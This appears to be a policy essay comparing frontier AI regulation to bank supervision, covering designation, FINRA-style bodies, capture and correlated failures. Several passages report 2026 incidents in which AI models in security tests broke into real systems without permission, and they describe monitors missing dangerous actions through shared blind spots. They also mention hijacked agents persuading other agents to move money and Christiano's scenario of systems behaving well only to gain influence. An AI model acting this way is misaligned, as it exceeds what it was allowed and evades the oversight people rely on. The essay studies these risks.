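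The grades and findings are confidential, so a bank can admit a weakness to its examiners without frightening depositors. But confidentiality can also hide slow supervision. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, its depositors had seen none of its supervisors' 31 unresolved warnings. That was about three times as many warnings as similar banks had, according to the Federal Reserve's own review.

Supervisors can also remove a bank's executives or order it to stop a dangerous practice. In 2018, after Wells Fargo's staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017. The limit lasted until June 2025.

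An examiner at a frontier developer could read test results before the company edited them for publication, and inspect models that only the company's staff use. A supervisor could copy the Wells Fargo order by capping the computing power a developer uses for training at its current level until the developer improved its security. The supervisor could keep a flaw confidential until the developer had fixed it and then publish its findings, so that outsiders could judge the supervisor as well as the developer.

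### Designating firms that are not banks

Before the rescue of AIG in 2008, the Federal Reserve had no authority over the company. Congress responded in 2010 by creating the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary. The council can designate a nonbank financial company for supervision by the Federal Reserve if two-thirds of the voting members, including the chair, agree that the company's distress or activities could threaten American financial stability (Federal Register, 2026).

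The council designated AIG, Prudential and General Electric's lending arm in 2013, and MetLife in 2014. General Electric sold most of its lending business and the designation was removed, which suggests that designation can lead a firm to become less dangerous. A judge overturned MetLife's designation in 2016, partly because the council had not weighed the costs. The last designated firms lost that status during the first Trump administration, and the council has not designated another in over a decade, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*.

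Meanwhile, the council keeps rewriting its guidance on how to use the power.

| Guidance | Where the council starts | Cost-benefit test | What counts as a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Individual firms | No | Significant damage to the economy |
| 2019 | Risky activities across the market | Yes | Severe damage to the economy |
| 2023 | Either firms or activities | No | Substantial harm to the financial system's ability to support the economy |
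| March 2026 (proposed) | Risky activities across the market | Yes | Severe damage to the economy |

The council voted unanimously to publish the latest version, according to the U.S. Treasury (2026). The law firm Debevoise concludes in *Back to the Future* (2026) that this version would make the path to designation longer and narrower. The council would first ask existing regulators to deal with a risk, and it would tell a company how it could avoid designation. It would also consider whether regulation threatens stability by holding back growth.

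The cost-benefit test requires the council to estimate how likely the company is to get into trouble. A similar test would be very hard to apply to AI, because nobody has the data to show which estimate of the risk is right. In the earlier example of a $1,000 billion catastrophe with a 1% yearly chance, supervision that halved the chance would be worth $5 billion a year. If officials thought the chance was one in 10,000, the same supervision would be worth only $50 million a year, and they might decide it was too expensive.

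The council could not designate a frontier developer, because the law covers only companies with at least 85% of their revenue or assets in finance. Congress would have to create a new power, perhaps along the lines of Mehta's tier for systemically important AI institutions.

### Supervising the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI. They think developers resemble banks more than drug companies. A drug company's actions rarely make a drug riskier after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product dangerous.

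Their case against thresholds for individual models rests partly on OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024. It outperformed many frontier models at coding, but its training almost certainly used fewer than the 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations specified in a failed California bill. A rule that applied only to models with proven dangerous abilities would be worse, since developers would have a reason not to look for those abilities.

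A company might try to avoid the $1 billion test by splitting its research between two subsidiaries that each spend $900 million. Banking law already handles this by checking whether the same owners control both companies, and such a split would be easy to spot in an industry with so few frontier developers. A more serious problem is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend far less. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit having no very good answer, though they think the leading developers would still need special attention.

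Their proposal includes an equivalent of designation but deliberately doesn't specify what should follow. The possibilities they list range from regular disclosure to inspections as intensive as those at nuclear plants.

In September 2026 Jensen proposed bank-style oversight for companies with more than 5% of computing capacity. No more than 19 companies could exceed that share at once, which would keep the supervisor's job manageable. But a company could fall below the threshold while its capacity grew. If a developer with 6% of all capacity doubled its computers while everyone else tripled theirs, its share would fall to about 4%. The rule would also have to specify whose share includes rented computers, because many developers rent from cloud companies.

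### An industry body modelled on FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers. Most brokers must belong to it, and they fund it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its rules and hears appeals.

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a similar body for frontier AI. Days later, news broke that the White House was reviewing a version that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop (Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). That version would answer to the SEC, according to Fortune (2026). Under Google's plan, developers would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling in the United States.

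*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) presents the most detailed design, an industry body overseen by a government agency. Any American developer with a model trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to join. The body's staff would examine the developer's work from the choice of training data to monitoring after release, and would also test models that only the developer uses. They could require extra testing, while the agency could suspend a model or impose large fines. The agency could also require the body to write a rule by a deadline, and write its own if the body's response was inadequate.

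Thomas would base that agency on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing unit in the Commerce Department, because the SEC lacks the expertise to judge biological or cyber threats. The industry body could pay engineers about $1 million a year, which Congress would not allow for civil servants. A charge on providers of computing power would fund the body, so it would not depend directly on the developers it examined.

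This design provides examiners, enforceable rules and orders to stop, which cover most of a bank supervisor's functions. It also gives a private body a great deal of power. The Cato Institute points out that expelling a developer could keep its products off the market. American courts do not allow private bodies to make binding rules without government approval. The law professor Kevin Frazier has written a paper on whether such a body for AI would survive a constitutional challenge, which Legal Theory Blog summarises in *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026).

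The Council on Foreign Relations article *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* supports the general idea but compares industry funding to the way banks paid credit rating agencies. It recommends that AI companies not fund the work of defining what "safe" means, though they could pay for shared testing equipment. It also warns that a body with early access to every frontier model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, a problem FINRA has never had.

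### Graham Steele's reply

Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us*, argues that a self-regulatory body could be one part of AI regulation but could never replace the rest. Steele, a former Treasury official now at the Roosevelt Institute, also warns against a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. In *Fear Itself* (2026), published a week earlier, the institute's president, Elizabeth Wilkins, accepts that the dangers are real but wants democratic oversight that includes workers and civil society.

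The 2008 crisis supports Steele's main point. From 2004 the SEC supervised the big American investment banks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme in September 2008, after Lehman's bankruptcy, and said the previous six months had shown that "voluntary regulation does not work".

That history counts against the voluntary first stage of Google's plan more than against Thomas's design, which makes membership compulsory and lets a government agency overrule the industry. Steele and Thomas may therefore disagree less than the word "self-regulation" suggests. The agency would need enough experts of its own, however, because without them it could only approve what the industry sent it.

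### What is in force or pending

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. These developers must assess and reduce the risks, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide revenue and require them to restrict or withdraw a model.

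California's law has required safety plans, whistleblower protections and incident reports within 15 days since January 2026. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that from January 2027, New York will require developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue to publish safety plans and report critical incidents within 72 hours. An Illinois law also takes effect in January 2027 and will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

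In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX voluntarily agreed at the White House to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know what to check.

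Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

| Measure | Banking function it supplies | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Power to demand information, fine developers and withdraw models | Resident examiners and approval before release |
| California and New York laws | Regular disclosure and incident reports | Examiners with access to the company |
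| Illinois law | Independent yearly audits | Continuous supervision by officials |
| White House accord | Internal controls and outside audits | Legal force |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | A federal regulator that can stop a model | Binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Approval before release, similar to a licence | Evaluators based in the companies |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | A quick start, since most measures would take 18 months |

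The American government has already stopped a model without any of these bills. Thomas writes that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to disable Fable 5, and that the restriction ended after informal negotiations. That was faster than most bank enforcement, but developers cannot prepare for rules that officials improvise. A bank, by contrast, usually knows which ratio or practice led to an order and how to get the order lifted.

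### Capture

Supervisors can come to serve the companies they oversee, a problem called regulatory capture. Resident examiners are vulnerable because they spend every day with a bank's staff and may want jobs there. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervision had failed before the crisis. Beim found that its examiners deferred too much to the banks. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would run the same risk, and the very high salaries at AI companies would make it worse. Moving evaluators between companies every year or two would help, as would a waiting period before they could take a job at an AI company.

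FINRA's board is a more recent warning. In 1996 the SEC found that brokers had gained undue influence over FINRA's predecessor and required the board to include more outsiders. In 2026 the board had ten industry seats and a majority of public members, according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026). Thomas and the Council on Foreign Relations both treat that majority as a defence against capture. But Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that on 2 November FINRA asked the SEC to let industry members outnumber public members by one or two.

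FINRA argues that it no longer has the conflict behind the 1996 order, because its predecessor sold the Nasdaq stock market in 2006, and that the SEC would still oversee it. Those arguments are reasonable for a body that polices brokers, but an AI body could make equally reasonable ones after a few years without trouble. Congress should therefore write the public majority into law rather than leave it to the body's own rules.

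A government agency can also be too close to politicians. American presidents can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. Thomas therefore thinks a private board with long, staggered terms would be better protected from political pressure. But such a board would be no safer if developers dominated it.

### Compliance costs and established companies

Suppose supervision costs every developer $20 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with $100 million would spend 20%. The large company might welcome the rules because they keep competitors out, which is why Steele's warning about established companies matters. Fewer competitors would also make each developer harder to suspend.

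Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold and New York's $500 million threshold would exempt the smaller company. Thomas would include startups so that they could vote on the rules, and argues that the cost would be small compared with that of training a frontier model. This argument is persuasive for a startup that has raised billions, but less so for one that fine-tunes an existing model. Thomas also wants the government agency to set the threshold, because established developers would have an interest in choosing one that suited them.

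A threshold can also leave out dangerous companies. INSEAD Knowledge gives the example of small firms whose AI products affect the safety of critical infrastructure. A supervisor could apply light duties, such as incident reports, to all of them and reserve resident examiners for frontier developers.

### Loosening after a crisis

Until 2018, American banks with at least $50 billion in assets automatically faced the strictest rules. That year, ten years after Lehman failed, Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $210 billion when it collapsed. The Federal Reserve's review found that the looser rules that followed the change and a less assertive style of supervision had made it harder to supervise the bank effectively.

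Philipp Paech, who wrote a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) on what digital regulators can learn from finance, sees the same cycle in AI. He notes in *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment* that in May 2026 European lawmakers agreed to postpone duties on high-risk AI systems, in some cases until 2028. Systems already in use before the new deadlines will be exempt. These duties cover uses such as hiring and are separate from the rules for frontier models, but the delay shows how quickly governments can lose their resolve. The EU loosened its rules before they had been tested, whereas Congress waited a decade after the banking crisis to loosen bank rules.

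Governments can make rules harder, though not impossible, to loosen. They can put the main duties in legislation, as with the public majority, and require regulators to publish the expected effect of any change. Without such safeguards, supervision can weaken even when the law barely changes. The US Financial Stability Oversight Council still has nearly the same legal power to designate firms for supervision that it received in 2010, but a change of administration can determine whether anyone expects it to use that power.

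### How the Basel Committee works without a treaty

A developer that dislikes one country's rules may train its models in another. Banks have been able to move business between countries in this way for much longer, and the Basel Committee is the main attempt to limit it. Central bank governors from ten leading economies and Switzerland founded the committee in 1974, after the failure of the German bank Herstatt caused losses at banks abroad.

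The Basel Committee's standards have no legal force until a country adopts them. Officials from other countries then review that country's version and publish a grade. In 2014 they rated the EU's version of Basel III "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades. Countries can also put pressure on each other by restricting access to their markets. Since 1991, for example, the Federal Reserve has been able to keep out a foreign bank whose home country does not supervise it properly.

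This has given most large economies similar capital rules, but it cannot make a powerful member keep to the timetable. No country wants to put its own banks at a disadvantage by acting alone, and Britain delayed the last parts of Basel III until 2027 partly because it was unclear what the United States would do.

Paech thinks digital regulation is a harder case than banking because bank supervisors at least share the goal of stability, while governments disagree about privacy, competition and free expression. An AI committee could avoid many of those disputes by dealing only with catastrophes, such as criminals getting help to make a pathogen, which few governments want. The committee could also start small, because only a few countries have frontier developers, but China would have to take part. China has belonged to the Basel Committee since 2009 but was not a founding member of the international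 network of government AI safety institutes in 2024.

The committee would also need something to standardise, and AI evaluators have no agreed measure of danger that they could compare across countries, as bank regulators compare capital ratios. The committee could begin with procedures, such as which abilities to test for and how soon to report an incident. Reviewing those procedures would not require countries to show foreign officials their developers' models, just as Basel's reviews of national rules do not require countries to open each bank's books.

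Market access would give regulators some leverage over developers abroad. Thomas would forbid American cloud companies from offering a foreign model unless it met American safety rules, so a developer that moved abroad would still have to meet those rules to reach American business customers. Google has suggested that countries could eventually recognise one another's approvals. But neither measure would stop someone from downloading a model's weights and running them privately, so a country with lax rules could still endanger people everywhere else.

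## Do AI systems fail together, as banks do?

Copies of one AI model share its faults, and models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, so AI systems can fail together much as banks do. But most of the evidence comes from exam questions and similar tests, and nobody has measured how often serious failures coincide. And some AI catastrophes would need only one system to fail.

### Common exposure, contagion and panic

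Banks exposed to the same risk can fail together even if they owe one another nothing. When American interest rates rose sharply around 1980, most savings and loan associations began losing money at the same time. They had lent to home buyers at fixed rates for up to 30 years, and now had to pay savers more than the mortgages earned.

Contagion requires a link between institutions. For example, on 26 June 1974, several banks paid German marks to Herstatt in Frankfurt and expected dollars in New York later that day. German officials closed Herstatt before it paid the dollars, and the banks never received them.

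A panic can hit an institution that has neither problem. In September 2008, clients pulled so much money out of a $12 billion money market fund run by Putnam Investments that the company closed it, although the fund owned no Lehman debt. Clients withdrew because so many links were hidden that they could not tell which funds were safe.

AI systems have a counterpart to each, and the remedies differ.

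| | Possible AI counterpart | What would limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Common exposure | A bad update reaches every copy of a model | Different models, gradual updates |
| Contagion | A hijacked agent sends malicious instructions to other agents | Fewer connections between agents |
| Panic | After one accident, hospitals everywhere switch off their AI systems | Quick and credible information about which systems are safe |

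Computers that share ordinary software can fail together on a large scale. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world.

### The formula behind bank capital rules

Bank capital rules deal mainly with common exposure. The international formula gives each borrower an imaginary score for the year:

score = √ρ × economy + √(1 − ρ) × own luck

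"Economy" and "own luck" are random numbers from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation, ρ, runs from 0 to 1 and determines how much the borrower's score depends on the economy. A borrower with a 1% chance of default defaults if its score falls below −2.33, the cutoff for the lowest 1% of the curve. Economists call this a single-factor model because the economy is the only thing the borrowers share.

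Now take a year so bad that it comes only once in 1,000, when the economy's number is −3.09. If ρ is 0.2, the economy lowers every borrower's score by 0.447 × 3.09, or 1.38. A borrower then defaults if its own luck is below −1.06, which is true of about 15% of borrowers. For any average chance of default p, the formula is:

share defaulting = Φ[(Φ⁻¹(p) + 3.09 × √ρ) / √(1 − ρ)]

Φ turns a number into the share of the bell curve that lies below it, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. With p at 1%, a large pool of loans behaves like this:

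| Correlation (ρ) | Share defaulting in a typical year | Share defaulting in a one-in-1,000 year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 15% |
| 0.6 | 0.01% | 54% |
| 0.9 | Almost none | 97% |

The long-run average default rate is 1% in every row, but a higher correlation concentrates the defaults in fewer years. For a loan to a large company with a 1% chance of default, the international rules set the correlation, ρ, at about 0.19, so the bank needs enough capital to cover a year in which roughly 15% of such borrowers default.

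### Copies of one model

Suppose 1,000 companies each run an agent built on the same AI model, and each agent has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a year. The shared factor here is the condition of the model, such as whether its latest update contains a fault or whether someone has found a way round its safeguards. With no correlation, about ten agents fail every year. At a correlation of 0.6, no agents fail in a typical year, but about 540 fail in the worst year in 1,000. At a correlation of 1, all 1,000 fail together once a century on average. A few years with few failures would therefore be weak evidence of safety, as was true of mortgages before 2008.

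Nobody knows how correlated serious AI failures would be, but *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) gives a rough idea for simple mistakes. The researchers asked small models for rough estimates of unknown quantities. When one model answered the same question twice, its two errors had a correlation of 0.91. At that correlation, 30 answers are worth about 1.1 independent ones. Nearly all of the correlation came from the question, which biased the model's answers in the same direction each time. Copies working on different tasks could fail much more independently, unless an attack or a bad update reached all of them.

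In the second chapter of their monograph, Nagaraj and Lee show why adding more agents does not dilute the shared risk. In their example, a shared event has a 3% chance of causing a loss of 1 per agent. Each agent also has accidents of its own, which cause an average loss of 0.15, so the expected loss is 0.18 per agent. They then look at the average loss in the worst 5% of cases.

In a very large fleet, losses from separate accidents always average out to about 0.15 per agent, but losses from the shared event don't average out. The shared event occurs in three-fifths of the worst 5% of cases, so the average loss per agent in those cases is 0.6 + 0.15, or 0.75. Simulations with up to 2,048 agents settled at about the same figure. Without the shared event, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases would fall towards 0.15 as the fleet grew.

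Nagaraj and Lee stress that all these numbers are illustrative. They also admit that the chance of a shared event is the hardest number to estimate, because an operator may have seen one such event or none. They therefore show that a large fleet does not protect against a shared fault, but not how likely such a fault is.

An operator can reduce the shared risk by giving an update to a few agents first. If 5% of the agents get a bad update and the operator notices the fault in time, the other 95% never get it. This doesn't help with a flaw that was already in every copy, and preventing irreversible harm requires stronger measures.

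### Do different companies' models spread the risk?

The operator could also use several models. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, splitting the fleet between two models would reduce the average loss in the worst 5% of cases from 0.75 to about 0.66, and using ten would reduce it to about 0.32. But that calculation assumes the models fail independently, and several studies suggest they often do not.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models that answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

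Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each company interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 companies chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each company instead used a language model picked at random from a group of 20, about 20% of applicants got no interview. Some of the agreement between models is legitimate, because some applicants are unsuitable, but using different models did not make the decisions independent.

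Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement that the models' accuracy would produce by chance. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group that came from other developers.

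The pattern also appears in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that rate, two judges that are each wrong in 8% of cases would both be wrong in about 5% of cases, compared with 0.6% by chance.

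To express what a panel is worth, Hossain and colleagues divide the number of judges, n, by 1 + (n − 1) × the average correlation of their errors. These are their results for 400 pairs of responses:

| Panel | Number of judges | Equivalent number of independent judges | Majority vote correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller models with public weights | 5 | 2.8 | 71% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 1.4 | 93% |
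| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 1.9 | 90% |
| All eleven models | 11 | 3.8 | 92% |

Adding the weaker models doubled the panel's independence, but the three strongest models were still more accurate alone. A hospital choosing a backup AI system could face the same trade-off, since a more independent backup may be less accurate.

Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the overlap. If the key is wrong and three models are right, the test counts their correct answers as three identical errors. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random mistakes to the key barely changed the correlation among the weaker judges. But a few mistakes in the key could matter more for judges that are right 92% of the time, because they make so few errors.

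Forecasting questions largely avoid this problem because events settle the answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By contrast, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) measured how far models' responses drifted on 62 tasks and found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini. Most of the other models formed a cluster with an average correlation of 0.90. The similarity between two models evidently depends on the task, so a regulator should not assume that one figure applies to every task.

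### Can the bank formula handle these correlations?

These correlations cannot be used directly as ρ in the bank formula, because ρ is the correlation between borrowers' hidden scores, not between their defaults. If each borrower has a 1% chance of default, a ρ of 0.2 produces a correlation of only about 0.02 between defaults.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) studied the errors of 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics. The raw correlation of their errors was 0.53, which Chen converted to a correlation of 0.78 between hidden scores. With that value, the single-factor formula predicted that all 67 models would fail together on 2.1% of the problems. They did so on 5.2%. Incorrectly using the raw correlation would have given a prediction of only 0.16%.

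The 5.2% comes from only 17 problems, so the true rate could be between 3% and 8%, and a few errors in the answer key would account for some of the gap. But more elaborate models also predicted only about half of what Chen observed, or less. Chen compares this weakness to that of the models banks used for collateralised debt obligations. A regulator who used the bank formula for AI could therefore underestimate the worst cases even after measuring the correlation correctly.

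The more immediate danger is that AI models used to monitor other models may miss more dangerous actions when the two share blind spots. Suppose a monitoring model misses 10% of dangerous actions in general, but 50% of those by a model with similar blind spots. A developer that relied on the first figure would underestimate the number of undetected actions by the similar model by a factor of five. Goel and colleagues found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes, even after allowing for accuracy. However, none of these studies measured attempts to cause harm, and two models that fail on the same mathematics problem may not both comply with the same request from a terrorist.

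### The break-ins during tests in 2026

In 2026, security tests by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute led AI models to act without permission against real computer systems, according to Martin's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (2026). *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Google also confirmed that its Gemini model had entered real companies' systems.

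*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents involving Anthropic's models. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected the models to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

The similar timing of these incidents is weak evidence that several companies' models share a fault. Anthropic disclosed its incidents between 30 July and 9 September. Once one company has admitted a break-in, others have a reason to search their own records and may announce old incidents in the same month. Developers' models also reached similar levels of hacking ability at about the same time, and the developers ran similar tests. The common weakness might therefore lie in how companies isolate their tests rather than in the models. Nobody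 can calculate whether the incidents clustered more than they would by chance, because it is unclear how many similar tests ended without trouble.

A direct experiment would be more informative. Testers could put each company's model in the same sealed environment, with the same misleading instructions and the same clues that the targets were real. If most of the models ignored the clues, they would share a weakness. Reports pooled across companies, as Mehta proposes, could help investigators decide which weaknesses to test for.

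### When one agent infects another

Agents that share tools, passwords or messages can also pass trouble on. Nagaraj and Lee describe contagion with a branching ratio, the average number of other agents that each compromised agent compromises in turn. Epidemiologists use a similar number for diseases. Below 1, an outbreak dies out. Above 1, it can reach a large share of the fleet, S, which satisfies the equation:

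S = 1 − e<sup>−branching ratio × S</sup>

For example, each agent might have connections to four others on average.

| Chance that a connection passes on the attack | Branching ratio | Size of the outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 | About five agents on average |
| 30% | 1.2 | 31% of the fleet, if it takes hold |
| 50% | 2.0 | 80% of the fleet, if it takes hold |

A small change in security can therefore make a large difference near the threshold. An operator can lower the branching ratio by using different models, so that an attack that works on one fails on the next. It can also divide the fleet into groups that cannot reach each other. With a branching ratio of 2, 16 such groups would limit an outbreak that starts in one place to 5% of all agents, but an attacker who could start in every group would still reach 80%.

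Agents can also persuade one another. A hijacked agent might tell another agent that the boss has approved a payment, and the second agent would then send the money using its own legitimate permissions. Nagaraj and Lee add this route to the branching ratio. A ratio of 0.8 from technical attacks alone is below the threshold of 1, but persuasion that adds 0.4 raises the total to 1.2. Adding the ratios assumes that a tricked agent also spreads the technical attack. If it can only pass on the trick, the larger of the two ratios is the one to compare with the threshold, and at 0.8 the same fleet would stay below it.

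The exact threshold also assumes random connections. A real company may have one central agent that talks to all the others, and compromising that agent would be much worse than compromising an average one.

### When agents follow the crowd

A panic could start even if every agent used a different model. Nagaraj and Lee suppose that agents copy one another a little in calm conditions and much more under stress. In their example, this raises the average harm per agent from 0.17 to 0.38 in a stressed period, even though the agents share no software. Buying models from more companies wouldn't help, because the agents would still copy one another.

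Whether agents behave this way is an open question. Nagaraj and Lee cite a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee, who gave language models a trading game that financial professionals had played. The models ignored their own information to follow earlier traders in 0% to 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. When the researchers told the models to maximise profit, they began to follow the crowd when this was profitable. The assumption that matters here is that models follow the crowd more under stress, and nobody has yet tested it.

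### Christiano's cascade

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a combination of all these dangers in *What failure looks like* (2019), before companies made much practical use of language models. In one of the essay's two scenarios, society comes to depend on many automated systems, some of which behave well only because good behaviour brings them influence. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack then causes a few systems to fail. Their failure creates conditions unlike any in the other systems' training, so those systems begin to fail too, and frightened people make things worse.

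In this story, the systems' common exposure is their dependence on familiar conditions. They may come from different companies and have no direct connections, yet one large shock takes them all outside those conditions, and they fail. Christiano also warned that fixing every small failure promptly could leave society without a medium-sized warning before a catastrophe. A pool of highly correlated loans follows a similar pattern, with many years of low losses and then a year of very high ones.

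Christiano argued that this scenario could happen, but he did not estimate how many systems would have to fail before society could not recover. The scenario depends on systems with hidden aims, but the cascade could happen without them. A power company's forecasting agent could give bad advice in an unprecedented storm simply because it had never seen one.

### Where the comparison becomes literal

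AI can also cause banks themselves to fail together. In a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors published on 31 August 2026, Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) and governor of the Bank of England, called frontier AI's effect on cyber risk the most immediate concern. Frontier AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyberattacks enough to undermine confidence in the whole market, according to the FSB's summary (2026).

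Many banks use the same software and cloud providers, so a flaw that an AI model finds in one provider's product could be a common exposure for them all. Martin quotes Bailey's advice to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". Bailey added that firms should be able to rebuild their systems from empty machines. Britain's National Risk Register describes an attack that overwrites financial records and causes damage that takes years to repair. If customers stopped trusting their account balances, they might withdraw money even from banks that had lost no records, as in an ordinary bank panic.

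The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026) describes a similar dependence in the euro area and says that relying heavily on a few outside providers increases operational risk. The bank's researchers also found that firms using the same AI technology can face shared risks even if one uses it to detect fraud and another to manage investments (EconoTimes, *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*, 2026).

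Meng and Chen found a possible sign of common exposure among American investors. During market stress, the spread of returns grew by 41% among investors who relied on human judgment, but by only 8% among AI-driven investors. This would make sense if AI-driven investors made the same errors in good times and bad. But the data are quarterly and cover few crises, so the comparison is only suggestive.

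Financial regulators have the right tools for much of this, but much less influence over the release of the models that find the flaws. Bailey asked governments to make safe release a priority, and the FSB warned that many countries still lack safeguards for developing and releasing advanced models.

### One failure may be enough

A failure at a single AI developer could cause a catastrophe without spreading to other developers. If one model helps a group make and release a dangerous pathogen, the harm occurs even if other companies' models would have refused. Crockett's point that the occasional failure of one bank was not the problem therefore doesn't apply to this kind of failure.

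Using many different models could even make such a catastrophe more likely, because an attacker can try them all and needs only one to give the fatal help. Suppose ten models each have a 1% yearly chance of giving it. The chance that at least one of them fails in a given year is 9.6% if their failures are independent, but only 1% if they always fail together.

A regulator therefore has to ask how many systems must fail to cause a particular disaster. Hospitals need at least one working system, so they should avoid relying on copies of one model. Dangerous biological knowledge can leak through a single model, so the safeguards on the weakest model matter most, which makes this a microprudential problem.

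### Rules that make systems alike

Bank rules can increase the correlation they are meant to control, as the economist Jón Danielsson and six colleagues argued in *An Academic Response to Basel II* (2001). If regulators encourage every bank to measure risk in the same way, a rise in measured risk will lead all of them to sell the same assets at once. The sales push prices down, measured risk rises again, and the banks sell more. Such rules rest on the assumption that a bank's reaction does not affect the market.

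Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin later compared this to the opening of London's Millennium Bridge in 2000. When the bridge swayed slightly, people adjusted their steps to keep their balance. Because they all felt the same movement, they adjusted in the same way and made the swaying worse.

Safety rules for AI could also make models more alike. If every developer trained its models to pass the same official test, or installed the same approved filter, one trick might defeat them all. The evidence on training is mixed. Goel and colleagues found that the trend toward more similar mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. But when Hossain and colleagues gave three different models the same kind of training on human preferences, the average correlation of their errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15.

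Except where they trade, AI models also have no market through which one model's reaction can set off the others. The main danger of uniform rules is therefore that the models will share a blind spot, and this has to be weighed against the benefit of making each model safer. Suppose a uniform rule halves the yearly chance of failure in each of the ten models from 1% to 0.5%, but makes them always fail together instead of independently. The chance that at least one fails drops from 9.6% to 0.5%, a large improvement if one failure is enough for a catastrophe. But the chance that all ten fail in the same year rises from practically zero to 0.5%, so hospitals that were counting on another model as a backup are more likely to be left without one.

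Regulators can get most of the benefit by requiring the same result from every developer and leaving the method open. Every developer would have to stop its models from helping to make a pathogen, but each would design its own safeguards, so an attacker who got past one company's defences would have to start again with the next.

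## What remains of the analogy when the harm cannot be undone?

The analogy holds mostly for the tools that act before a failure. Supervision, stress tests and limits on growth can make an AI catastrophe less likely, just as they can for a bank failure. The tools that protect the public after a bank fails work by moving money, which does little against irreversible harm. Deaths in an engineered epidemic are the clearest example.

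### Before and after a failure

| Tool | Before a bank fails | Once it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision and stress tests | Find weaknesses while the bank can still fix them | Little |
| Capital | Gives owners a reason to refuse bad gambles | Absorbs losses |
| Deposit insurance | Gives depositors less reason to run | Repays them |
| Lender of last resort | Reassures other lenders | Lends when nobody else will |
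| Resolution | Planning shows which services depend on the bank | Keeps payments going and passes losses to owners and bondholders |

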